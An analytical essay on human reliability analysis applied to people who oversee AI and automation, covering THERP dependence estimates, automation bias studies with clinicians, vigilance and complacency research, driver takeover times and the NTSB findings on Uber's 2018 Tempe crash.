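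Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, consider the concept of human error misleading and call current methods unfit for the complexity of modern society. But they say human reliability analysis is arguably most useful when designers use it to find possible errors and roughly rank them. They worry more about using it to estimate a total probability of failure for a licensing decision, because people trust the result too much.

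Reactor engineers wanted a figure for their operators' errors for a reason that also applies to people who oversee AI. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 100,000 km, and its maker relies on the driver to catch it. A risk model with no figure for the driver's failures predicts no crashes from these mistakes. If the driver misses one in five, the car will crash every 500,000 km. Leveson accepts that analysts often leave out factors they can't quantify, or invent a number for convenience, but takes this as a reason to abandon the calculation.

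The maker can avoid both the guess and the omission by assuming that the driver misses everything. If one crash every 100,000 km is acceptable, the maker needs no HEP; otherwise, it has to improve the car. This fits Bainbridge's advice not to build a plant whose safety depends on an impossible human response. The same assumption would rule out many current uses of AI in which a person is the main safeguard, including some where that person catches most of the mistakes.

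Analysts respond to the complaint about context by saying that their methods have changed. Moura, Beer and colleagues note in *Human error analysis* that ATHEANA and CREAM focus on the context of a task, with less emphasis on an error probability inherent in the person. Adhikari and colleagues consider the success of such methods "at best partial". Giving each context its own HEP answers much of Hollnagel's objection to a single number, but the analyst has to think of the contexts first.

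STPA has the same limitation, since an analyst who never thinks of the laboratory changing its codes won't write that scenario. But an incomplete list of scenarios can still lead to useful repairs, whereas a total probability that leaves out some ways to fail is too low by an unknown amount.

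## Do people repeat the AI's mistakes?

Assuming that a person and an AI make mistakes independently can make a risk estimate far too low. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the person who reviews its output normally misses 20% of errors. If the AI's mistakes don't influence the reviewer, both fail in 1% of cases (.05 × .20). If the reviewer trusts the AI and misses 80% of its errors, both fail in 4% of cases (.05 × .80). A hospital that tested the AI and the reviewer separately would get 5% and 20% in either situation.

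A person and an AI can both get a case wrong because the person relies too much on the AI or because the case is hard for both. Either way, human review catches fewer of the AI's mistakes than if their mistakes were independent.

### Five levels of dependence

THERP's equations for its five levels of dependence give the probability that a task fails when the one before it has failed. In each, k is the probability that it would have failed anyway:

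| Level | Equation | a | Result if k is .20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0 | .20 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 1/20 | .24 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 1/7 | .31 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 1/2 | .60 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show, all five have the same form:

P = a + (1 − a)k

*P* is the probability of failure after an earlier failure, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. For the reviewer who misses 80% of the AI's errors instead of 20%, *a* is .75, which means that three quarters of the judgements that would have been right become wrong because of the AI. So *a* is very close to the correct-to-incorrect rate that researchers measure in trials.

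When k is small, the result depends almost entirely on a. Under high dependence, a reviewer who would independently miss 1% of errors misses about 51%, and one who would independently miss 0.1% still misses about 50%. A more careful reviewer who trusts the AI just as much would therefore catch few additional errors.

Hamza, in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (2024), explains how analysts choose a level. They use low dependence by default when they can't be sure that two tasks are independent, and also for new crewmates who have little confidence in each other. They use high dependence when one person strongly influences the rest of the group. In a new crew, a supervisor who checks an operator may have low dependence, while an operator who checks the supervisor may have high dependence, because people are reluctant to question their superiors. Staff could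 treat an AI as a junior whose work needs checking or as an expert whose judgement they hesitate to challenge. If k, the chance of missing the AI's mistake when the check is independent, is .01, that chance rises to 6% with low dependence and 51% with high dependence.

THERP's developers set low, moderate and high dependence at about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from independence to certain failure. Yang and Park report that these values had no documented technical basis. In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann recommended revising the values once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

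The NRC's newer dependence model, which Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) describe in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, has a quick version. The analyst lists the effects of the first failure on the next task, such as leaving the crew with less time or a false idea of what is happening, then gives each effect a probability, d, and combines it with k. For a single effect, the result is

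1 − (1 − k)(1 − d) = d + (1 − d)k

which is THERP's formula with d in place of a. The analyst now has to give a reason for the dependence, which is an improvement, but somebody still has to find out how large d is when a doctor reads a wrong diagnosis from an AI.

Both methods were designed for pairs of human failures, so applying them to an AI assumes that people follow a machine much as they follow each other. An experiment that Sánchez describes supports this assumption. Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and the advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

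### Estimating dependence from counts

Analysts can estimate a if they know how often people fail after an earlier failure (p) and how often they would have failed without it (k). Rearranging the formula gives

a = (p − k)/(1 − k)

Yang and Park applied this to students who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates of a ranged from about .20 to 1. No single THERP level covers that range, but the estimates are very uncertain because only 12 to 16 students attempted each pair. One of the two estimates of complete dependence comes from a single student who failed both actions.

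The choice of k, the independent error rate, is a larger problem. Yang and Park thought that earlier actions had influenced every action in the experiment, so they couldn't measure k and used SPAR-H's .001. But the students failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials, which suggests that .001 is much too low for them. If the true k were .10, the lowest estimate of a would fall from .20 to .11. Estimates of how far people repeat an AI's mistakes have the same weakness when nobody has measured how often people err without the AI.

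### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In the best-known experiment on this, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the researchers chose a category to present as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

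The group sizes in this table come from the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The values of *a* follow from the accuracy figures.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | .75 |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | .69 |
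| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | .45 |

For the inexperienced radiologists, p is .802 and k is .203, so a is .599/.797, or .75. That is well above THERP's value for high dependence. Even for the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, a is close to THERP's value.

These estimates are probably too high. The experiment had no readings without advice, so k is the radiologists' error rate when the advice was correct. If correct advice helped them, their unaided error rate was higher than .203, and wrong advice caused fewer of the errors than the estimates imply. With an unaided error rate of .40, a would be .67 for the inexperienced group. The unaided rate would have to be about .60 to bring a down to .5, so the dependence was high unless inexperienced radiologists put most of these mammograms in the wrong category when they work alone.

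Sánchez doubts that the results apply directly to screening, because the AI was fictitious, its errors were unusually common and the readings had no consequences for patients. BI-RADS categories also leave room for judgement, so a radiologist who was unsure between two categories may have had little reason to reject the AI's suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggested categories that were too high, an error that leads more often to an unnecessary test than to a missed cancer.

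### Experiments with an unaided comparison

Researchers can avoid the problem with k by having the same people read the same scans with and without the AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) did this with nine readers and 20 brain scans. In some of the scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with the false alarm. Counting every other rating as an error gives an a of .63.

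For moderately experienced readers, the number of unremarkable ratings fell from 18 to 14, so a was .22. For very experienced readers, the number was 19 both times, so a was zero. The second result is the clearest sign that some people can ignore an AI's mistakes, but 30 readings are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

For errors of omission, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases alone. These rates give k = .29, p = .61 and a = .45. The readers' eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it includes the unaided rate that Dratsch and colleagues lacked.

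Cusacovich and colleagues hid some of the AI's suggestions from the family doctors in their simulated consultations, so their study also provides a suitable k. If each match with a wrong suggestion counts as an error, k is .40 and p is .57, so a is about .28. The confidence interval is wide, and the true value of a could be anywhere from zero to about .6.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

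Doctors who received the planted errors chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. This gap understates the effect of wrong advice, because it includes the three cases where both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given planted errors were right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That gives an a of .32. The trial's adjusted difference between the groups was larger (18.3 percentage points) and gives an a of about .40. As in the mammography experiment, k is the error rate with correct advice, so both values of a may be too high.

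*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a smaller effect. Radiology residents assessed breast images alongside cancer risk estimates generated by ChatGPT-4 Turbo. The estimate was deliberately wrong in half of the 300 assessments. Residents chose the right management 84.0% of the time with a correct estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one, so a was about .20. Wrong estimates lowered accuracy among residents early in their training, but advanced residents did about as well with either. Some of the wrong estimates may have been too close to the correct ones to mislead them. In one example, the model rated a harmless lesion as intermediate risk instead of low.

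The estimates vary a great deal:

| Task | People | Source of k | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | Correct advice | .75 |
| Classifying mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | Correct advice | .45 |
| Rating brain scans with false alarms | Inexperienced readers | No AI | .63 |
| Rating brain scans with false alarms | Very experienced readers | No AI | 0 |
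| Finding cancers that the AI missed | Breast-screening readers | No AI | .45 |
| Diagnosing written cases | Doctors trained in AI | Correct advice | .32 to .40 |
| Diagnosing simulated patients | Family doctors | Suggestion hidden | .28 |
| Choosing management for breast lesions | Radiology residents | Correct advice | .20 |

Most of these values are well above .05, the value for low dependence, which an analyst would use by default. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the independent miss rate is 20%, low dependence predicts that both will fail in 1.2% of cases. The predicted rate is 2.1% if a is .28 and 2.8% if a is .45, so the default would understate the joint failure rate by roughly half in either case.

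Experience seems to reduce dependence, as it did in all three experiments that compared people by experience. Dependence probably also increases when the AI is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A specialist can check a false alarm on a scan by looking again at one place, while a doctor checking the diagnosis of a complicated illness may have to work through the whole case. An analyst could use these differences to choose a level of dependence, but the experiments' tasks and measures differ too much to show how much each condition contributes.

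### Warnings about the AI

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes can help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to diagnose a fictitious disease by judging whether pictures of tissue samples showed more dark or light cells. This was easy enough to do without help. An AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about all ten samples that were 40% dark and 60% light, and right about the rest.

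Some students read beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and others nothing about accuracy. Their error rates on the samples that the AI got wrong were:

| What students read about the AI | Error rate | a |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | .25 |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | .15 |
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | .06 |

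These calculations set k to each group's error rate on samples that were 60% dark and 40% light, which were about as hard as those with wrong advice but came with correct advice. That rate was between 5% and 7% in all three groups, so the warning didn't make students noticeably worse at using good advice. Students who read about the 20% error rate did significantly better than those who read nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The difference between the two wordings of the warning could have been due to chance.

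Students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but they had still followed it on samples it got wrong. An analyst who assumes that people will resist an AI's mistakes once they know its error rate would be too optimistic.

A more general warning about errors and bias also worked in a second experiment. In a third, Vicente and Matute added a group who classified the samples without AI. This group made fewer errors than people who used the AI after a warning, so the warning gave only partial protection. This result applies to an AI with a systematic fault and a task that people could already do well, and a hospital would have little reason to buy an AI for such a task.

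In the experiments, some students went on making the AI's mistakes after the researchers turned it off. In the first experiment, those who had read nothing about accuracy still misclassified 19% of the samples that were 40% dark. If researchers measure people's unaided error rate after those people have used an AI, they may count some of the AI's influence as the people's own error. Their estimate of k would then be too high and their estimate of a too low.

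It is less clear whether training has a similar effect to a warning. The doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group. They might have followed more of it without the training.

### Explanations

An AI could help people catch its mistakes by explaining its answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that this applies to language models, which can explain a diagnosis in ordinary language. A doctor who reads that a diagnosis depends on a fever can check whether the patient has one.

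Overall, though, explanations haven't made a consistent difference. Vicente and Matute cite some studies finding that explanations reduce over-reliance and others finding that they increase it. They note that Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on the performance of people and AI together. Sánchez warns that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, and may not reflect how the AI reached its answer. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation of this kind can increase a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

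A trial could miss this harm if it measured only overall accuracy. Suppose an explanation makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, and that they make an error whenever they reject right advice and avoid one whenever they reject wrong advice. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the explanation raises overall accuracy by .95 × 10 − .05 × 10, or 9 points, but the doctors catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade, but it should then rely less on the doctors to catch those mistakes.

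Dratsch has suggested other measures, such as showing radiologists how confident the AI is in each answer and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Showing confidence levels can help only if the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong. The mammography experiment included neither measure, so its results don't show how much either would reduce a.

### AI as a second safeguard

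In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that a mediocre AI can still make work much safer. Language models had failed to identify more than 70% of laboratory hazards in a test, and the test's developers concluded that the models were unsafe to use. Radpour responds that people in laboratories miss hazards too. They get tired, concentrate on one task and overlook their surroundings, and stop noticing familiar dangers. Software doesn't get tired, so it may catch hazards that people miss.

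If a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, and their errors are independent, they both miss 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. For someone on a night shift who notices half of the hazards, the AI would reduce the share missed from 50% to 15%. These figures also assume that the person acts on every correct warning. Radpour accepts that the greatest danger arises when errors coincide because people defer to the AI, but expects this to be uncommon when the AI only advises people or audits their work.

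The experiments with clinicians are a reason to doubt this, since the AI only gave advice in all of them. Applying some of their values of a to Radpour's example, in which the person alone misses 20% of hazards, gives quite different results:

| a | Person misses, when the AI has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6% |
| .28 | 42% | 13% |
| .45 | 56% | 17% |
| .75 | 80% | 24% |

At .45, the AI still helps, but it reduces missed hazards by only 3 percentage points instead of 14. Above about .58, the person would do better without it. The AI's accuracy therefore matters more than Radpour suggests. If the AI missed only 5% of hazards, the two together could never miss more than 5%, however much the person relied on it, but an AI that misses more hazards than the person would alone can make the work more dangerous.

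Radpour's argument is much stronger if the person looks for hazards before seeing the AI's list. They can't copy a mistake they haven't seen, and if they then deal with everything on both lists, the AI can only reduce the number of hazards missed, though there will be more false alarms. Combining answers this way is harder in diagnosis, where a doctor usually has to choose between two answers. In the experiment on estimating the share of tumour cells, experts who saw the AI's advice after giving their own judgement changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

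A second reviewer may not be an independent check either, if both reviewers use the same AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes a study in which 15 physicians read ultrasound images of 900 breast lesions. With the AI, their accuracy improved slightly, and a measure of agreement between them rose from .54 to .68. Elnaeem considers this consistency the main clinical benefit. But if physicians agree more because they follow the same software, they are also more likely to make the same mistake when it is wrong.

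Hiding the AI's answer also doesn't help with cases that are hard for both people and the AI. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists working without the AI's help were wrong in 16.8% of their readings, and the AI was wrong in 2.3% of cases. If those errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 0.4% of the time, but both were wrong at least 1.5% of the time, about four times as often.

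## Do people notice when a reliable system fails?

People can correct a machine's mistake only if they notice it. The clinicians in the experiments on wrong advice each had a case and a question to answer about it. By contrast, someone watching an automated plant or sitting behind the wheel of a self-steering car may wait hours for a failure and then have a few seconds to respond.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

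In the Second World War, the British discovered that a ship's lookout was effective for only about half an hour. After that, he was too likely to miss an enemy submarine or aircraft, even though his own life was at stake. Swain and Guttmann use this example in their 1980 draft to explain the *vigilance effect*, a loss of alertness in people who get too few signals. They illustrate it with a graph of effectiveness over two hours of a passive task, but give no error probabilities along the curve. The effect also helps explain why factory inspectors miss more defects when defects are rare and the work is passive. Researchers have since found it in people who watch for intrusions into computer networks, run semi-automated trains or control industrial processes.

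An AI's mistakes can be rare too, as they were in the lung pathology trial. But examining a slide is active work, so the decline over time probably matters less for a pathologist than for a driver with nothing to do.

For WASH-1400, Swain and Guttmann had assumed that control rooms were too busy for the vigilance effect to matter. They changed their minds after learning more about American and European plants, where operators often found the work dull, especially on evening and night shifts. Staff at one European plant asked for a television to watch when they weren't busy. In the draft, Swain and Guttmann allowed for boredom by assuming that operators would seldom notice an abnormal reading that set off no alarm.

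Rare mistakes are harder to catch even for someone who stays fully alert, because a sensible person needs more evidence before objecting to a system that is nearly always right. Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each of an AI's outputs. The suspicion averages 0 for correct outputs and 3 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the reviewer objects when it passes a cutoff. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the cutoff that produces the fewest errors in total is

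1.5 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / 3

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best cutoff | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% | 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right from wrong in every row, but misses seven times as many mistakes when they are rare. If real reviewers behave at all like this, reader studies with many planted mistakes will overstate how many mistakes people catch at work.

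A hospital could ask the reviewer to treat a missed mistake as 99 times worse than a needless objection. If 1% of outputs were wrong, the best cutoff would then return to 1.5. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would catch about nine of the ten mistakes but would also object to about 66 correct outputs. Few busy departments would tolerate that many needless objections for long.

People who notice signs that something is wrong may still not believe them. Swain and Guttmann describe a refinery fire that first appeared in the control room as a burst of alarms and strange readings. The operator ran upstairs and asked a technician, "What's wrong with my instruments?" By the time the operator returned, it was too late to limit the damage. Swain and Guttmann called this the *incredulity response*. They expected it from reactor crews too, because nobody they interviewed thought a very large pipe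 break would ever happen. They saw frequent drills as the only remedy. Commercial pilots had to practise emergencies in a simulator every six months, but many reactor operators got very little practice after their initial training.

### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation can make people worse at catching its failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They handled a tracking task and the fuel themselves, while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every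 ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. People therefore stopped watching the automation when they had other work to do and it gave them no new reason to check it. This differs from the lookouts' problem, since a lookout had only one job. The sessions also lasted no longer than the half hour for which a lookout stays effective, so they can't show what happens when someone does nothing but monitor for a whole shift.

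In a 2010 review of the research that followed, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. The US National Transportation Safety Board looked at this research after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites evidence of complacency from industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It adds that complacency is lower in simple tasks, and that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

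### Is looking away a mistake?

A person who has other work to do should check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one, so missing a failure isn't proof of complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000, arguing that to show complacency, researchers must first work out how often an ideal monitor would check the system and then show that people check it less often. A NASA definition that the NTSB quotes has the same difficulty. It describes complacency as resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", so anyone applying it must decide how much trust would have been justified.

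Suppose each look at a system costs c in lost work, the system fails λ times a minute, and a failure does h worth of harm for every minute that it goes unnoticed. If the person looks every t minutes, a failure lasts t/2 minutes on average before the next look. The total cost per minute is

c/t + λht/2

which is lowest when t = √(2c/λh). If the best interval is two minutes, the person notices half of all failures within a minute. Now suppose engineers make the system 100 times as reliable. The best interval becomes ten times as long, or 20 minutes, and the person notices only 5% of failures within a minute.

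The probability that this person fails to notice a failure within a minute (the HEP) has risen from .5 to .95 without any complacency. The work is also much safer, because for every 50 failures that used to go unnoticed for more than a minute, there is now about one.

The 1993 experiment fits this account only partly. People looked away when they had other work to do, which is sensible. But the group with constant reliability included people whose automation was unreliable throughout, and an ideal monitor would have watched it closely. A risk analyst has to include missed failures in the estimate whether they come from complacency or good sense. The cause matters more to an employer choosing a remedy. Telling staff to pay attention may help if they are careless, but if they are dividing their time sensibly, the employer has to take away some of their other work or add an alarm.

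### Why an average takeover time isn't a failure rate

Car studies have mostly measured how quickly drivers respond to a request to take over from the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%.

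Average takeover times vary widely. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues collected from four manufacturers, whose individual means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues analysed 520 cases from published research and found means between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. All of these averages exclude drivers who never responded, because they have no takeover time.

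Even a correct average doesn't show how much takeover times vary between drivers. Liang and colleagues report that these times are typically skewed to the right, so some drivers take far longer than average. To estimate how many will take over too late, an analyst needs the spread of the times and a deadline. EMBRACE's equation for reactor crews who run out of time can be used here because it assumes a right-skewed distribution.

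The means and standard deviations in this table are reported by Liang and colleagues and come from an experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which drivers had seven seconds to take over from the car. They are for young drivers with no other task. The last two columns are calculated from these figures with EMBRACE's equation.

| Traffic | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation | Later than 7 seconds | Later than 3 seconds |
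|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 s | 0.97 s | 0.2% | 28% |
| Medium | 3.32 s | 1.44 s | 2.3% | 51% |
| Heavy | 3.52 s | 1.17 s | 1.1% | 63% |

A driver who first touches the brake after seven seconds has no time left to avoid a collision. In another experiment in the review, drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to keep collisions within the researchers' limit. The deadline for taking over is therefore three seconds.

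Drivers in medium traffic were faster on average than drivers in heavy traffic, but about twice as many of them would miss a seven-second deadline because their times varied more. With a three-second deadline, more of the drivers in heavy traffic would miss it. An analyst who knew only the mean times would wrongly expect heavy traffic to produce more misses at seven seconds. The deadline affects the share of drivers who miss it far more than traffic does, and the choice of deadline depends on what the driver has to do after taking over.

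Some groups of drivers vary much more than reactor crews in how long they take to respond, and others vary a little less. EMBRACE's σ for the crews is .3403, while the 28 sets of takeover times that Liang and colleagues list as examples give values from about .26 to .56. If drivers have twice as long as the typical driver needs, about 0.4% will be late at the lowest σ and 11% at the highest. An analyst who used the crews' σ would predict 2%.

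Takeover time also depends on how much time the car allows. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds, 2.98 when they had 7 and 3.47 when they had 11. People respond faster when they have to, so an analyst can't assume that takeover times measured with a long deadline will hold for a short one. But drivers who hurry tend to steer and brake worse. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. They warn against making the total too long, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

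### Failures that come without a request

When a system fails silently, the driver has to work out from the road that something is wrong. The driver may not notice in time, or may notice but respond badly. If a driver notices 80% of silent failures in time and responds well to 95% of those, the driver deals with .80 × .95, or 76%, of all silent failures. Experiments with takeover requests mainly measure how well drivers respond once they know they need to act.

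McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, reviewed 83 studies of drivers taking over from automation. They identified silent failures, meaning failures without a warning, as a research priority because these failures had occurred in several fatal crashes. They then ran a simulator experiment in which 64 people rode at 65 mph in a line of three vehicles while the automation steered and kept its distance. After five miles, the vehicle ahead either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Half of the participants got a sound and a visual message to take over, and the other half got no alert. Each person did four drives, two of them with less time to respond.

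Drivers who got no warning had longer median takeover times in every condition, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This seems to conflict with the UC Davis experiment, in which a timely warning prevented many collisions, most likely because the conditions in this study were unusually easy. The researchers told the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, and McDonald and colleagues call the results a "best case scenario" for silent failures. Five miles at 65 mph also takes less than five minutes, whereas people in the 1993 flight simulation needed about 20 minutes to become complacent. Finally, the drivers met an emergency on every drive, so they would soon have learned to expect one.

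Eleven of the 256 drives (4.3%) ended in a crash. The crash rate was 6.3% in drives with a stalled car and 2.3% in those with a braking vehicle. McDonald and colleagues left the crashes out of their analysis, which is reasonable in a study of how people brake and steer, but a risk analyst would want to start with them. McDonald and colleagues also don't separate the crashes by whether the driver got a warning, so we can't tell from the crash figures how much the warning helped.

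They also modelled how a driver comes to notice a silent failure. As a car gets closer to an obstacle, the obstacle grows in the driver's view. *Looming* is the rate of this growth divided by the obstacle's current size, and it is roughly 1 divided by the number of seconds until a collision. In the model, the driver compares the looming that they see with the looming that they expect, and the difference adds to a running total of evidence, A:

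rate of change of A = k × (looming seen − looming expected) − M + random noise

The driver brakes when A reaches 1. The best fit to the experiment had k = 7.7 and M = −0.3. Suppose a driver expects no looming, because the automation normally keeps its distance, and then sees an obstacle ten seconds away. The difference between actual and expected looming is about .1, so A grows by 1.07 a second and the driver brakes after a little under a second. If the driver expects the automation to brake late, and so expects most of that looming, the difference might be only .02, and the driver takes about 2.2 seconds to brake. This may explain why someone can look straight at a hazard and respond late.

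The model matched the observed braking times better than a simple skewed distribution did. However, with M at −0.3, evidence builds up even without any looming, so a simulated driver who sees none still brakes after about 3.3 seconds on average. This version therefore can't represent a driver who is looking at a phone and never brakes.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

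| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The software calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for one second in case of a false alarm |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
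| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |

The software classified the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. The engineers also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The alert came only a fifth of a second before impact, so the failure was effectively silent. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

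About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, even though her phone was already streaming a television show. Her reactions would have looked normal in a takeover test that night.

The operator spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads before the crash looking down. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened during an earlier lap, on the same stretch of road as the crash. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted three seconds or more.

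The 34% isn't the chance that she would miss a hazard, because she could still respond if she looked up in time. Suppose a hazard appears at a random moment in those last three minutes and leaves four seconds to respond. She misses it completely only if she is already looking down and keeps looking down for another four seconds. Only the seven longer looks could have lasted long enough. The longest was 6.9 seconds, so such a hazard could have appeared during at most the first 2.9 seconds of each look. That is about 20 seconds in total, or 11% of the three minutes, so the chance of missing the hazard is at most about 11%. It would be higher if she had only two seconds to respond. To predict missed hazards, an analyst therefore needs to know how long people look away as well as how often.

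Uber had removed two safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017, its test cars carried a second operator, who noted unusual events on a laptop. The company then dropped the second operator and gave the driver a tablet to do the same task, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three.

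Nobody appears to have been checking on the remaining operator, either. A camera in the car filmed her, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, had never been reprimanded and had received a performance award. When the company reviewed recordings, usually after somebody reported a problem, it found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

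The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Streaming a television show is a deliberate violation, which a reliability analyst would normally treat separately from a lapse of attention. The two are hard to separate in this job because, as Bainbridge warned, people can't keep watching when very little happens, and a person who is bored for that long will look for something else to do.

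Human reliability tables would have predicted this operator's behavior poorly, but Uber hardly needed them. It could have measured how long its operators looked away from the road in a random sample of recordings. A few dozen hours of video would have given a much better estimate than any worksheet, and probably a reason to bring back the second operator. Uber restored the second operator after the crash and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

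### Driver assistance on the road

Ordinary drivers do a similar job in cars with Level 2 automation, which steer and control their own speed but require the driver to watch constantly. The NTSB found that inattention and over-reliance on automation were part of the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect inattentive drivers and alert them. Most replied with plans to do so.

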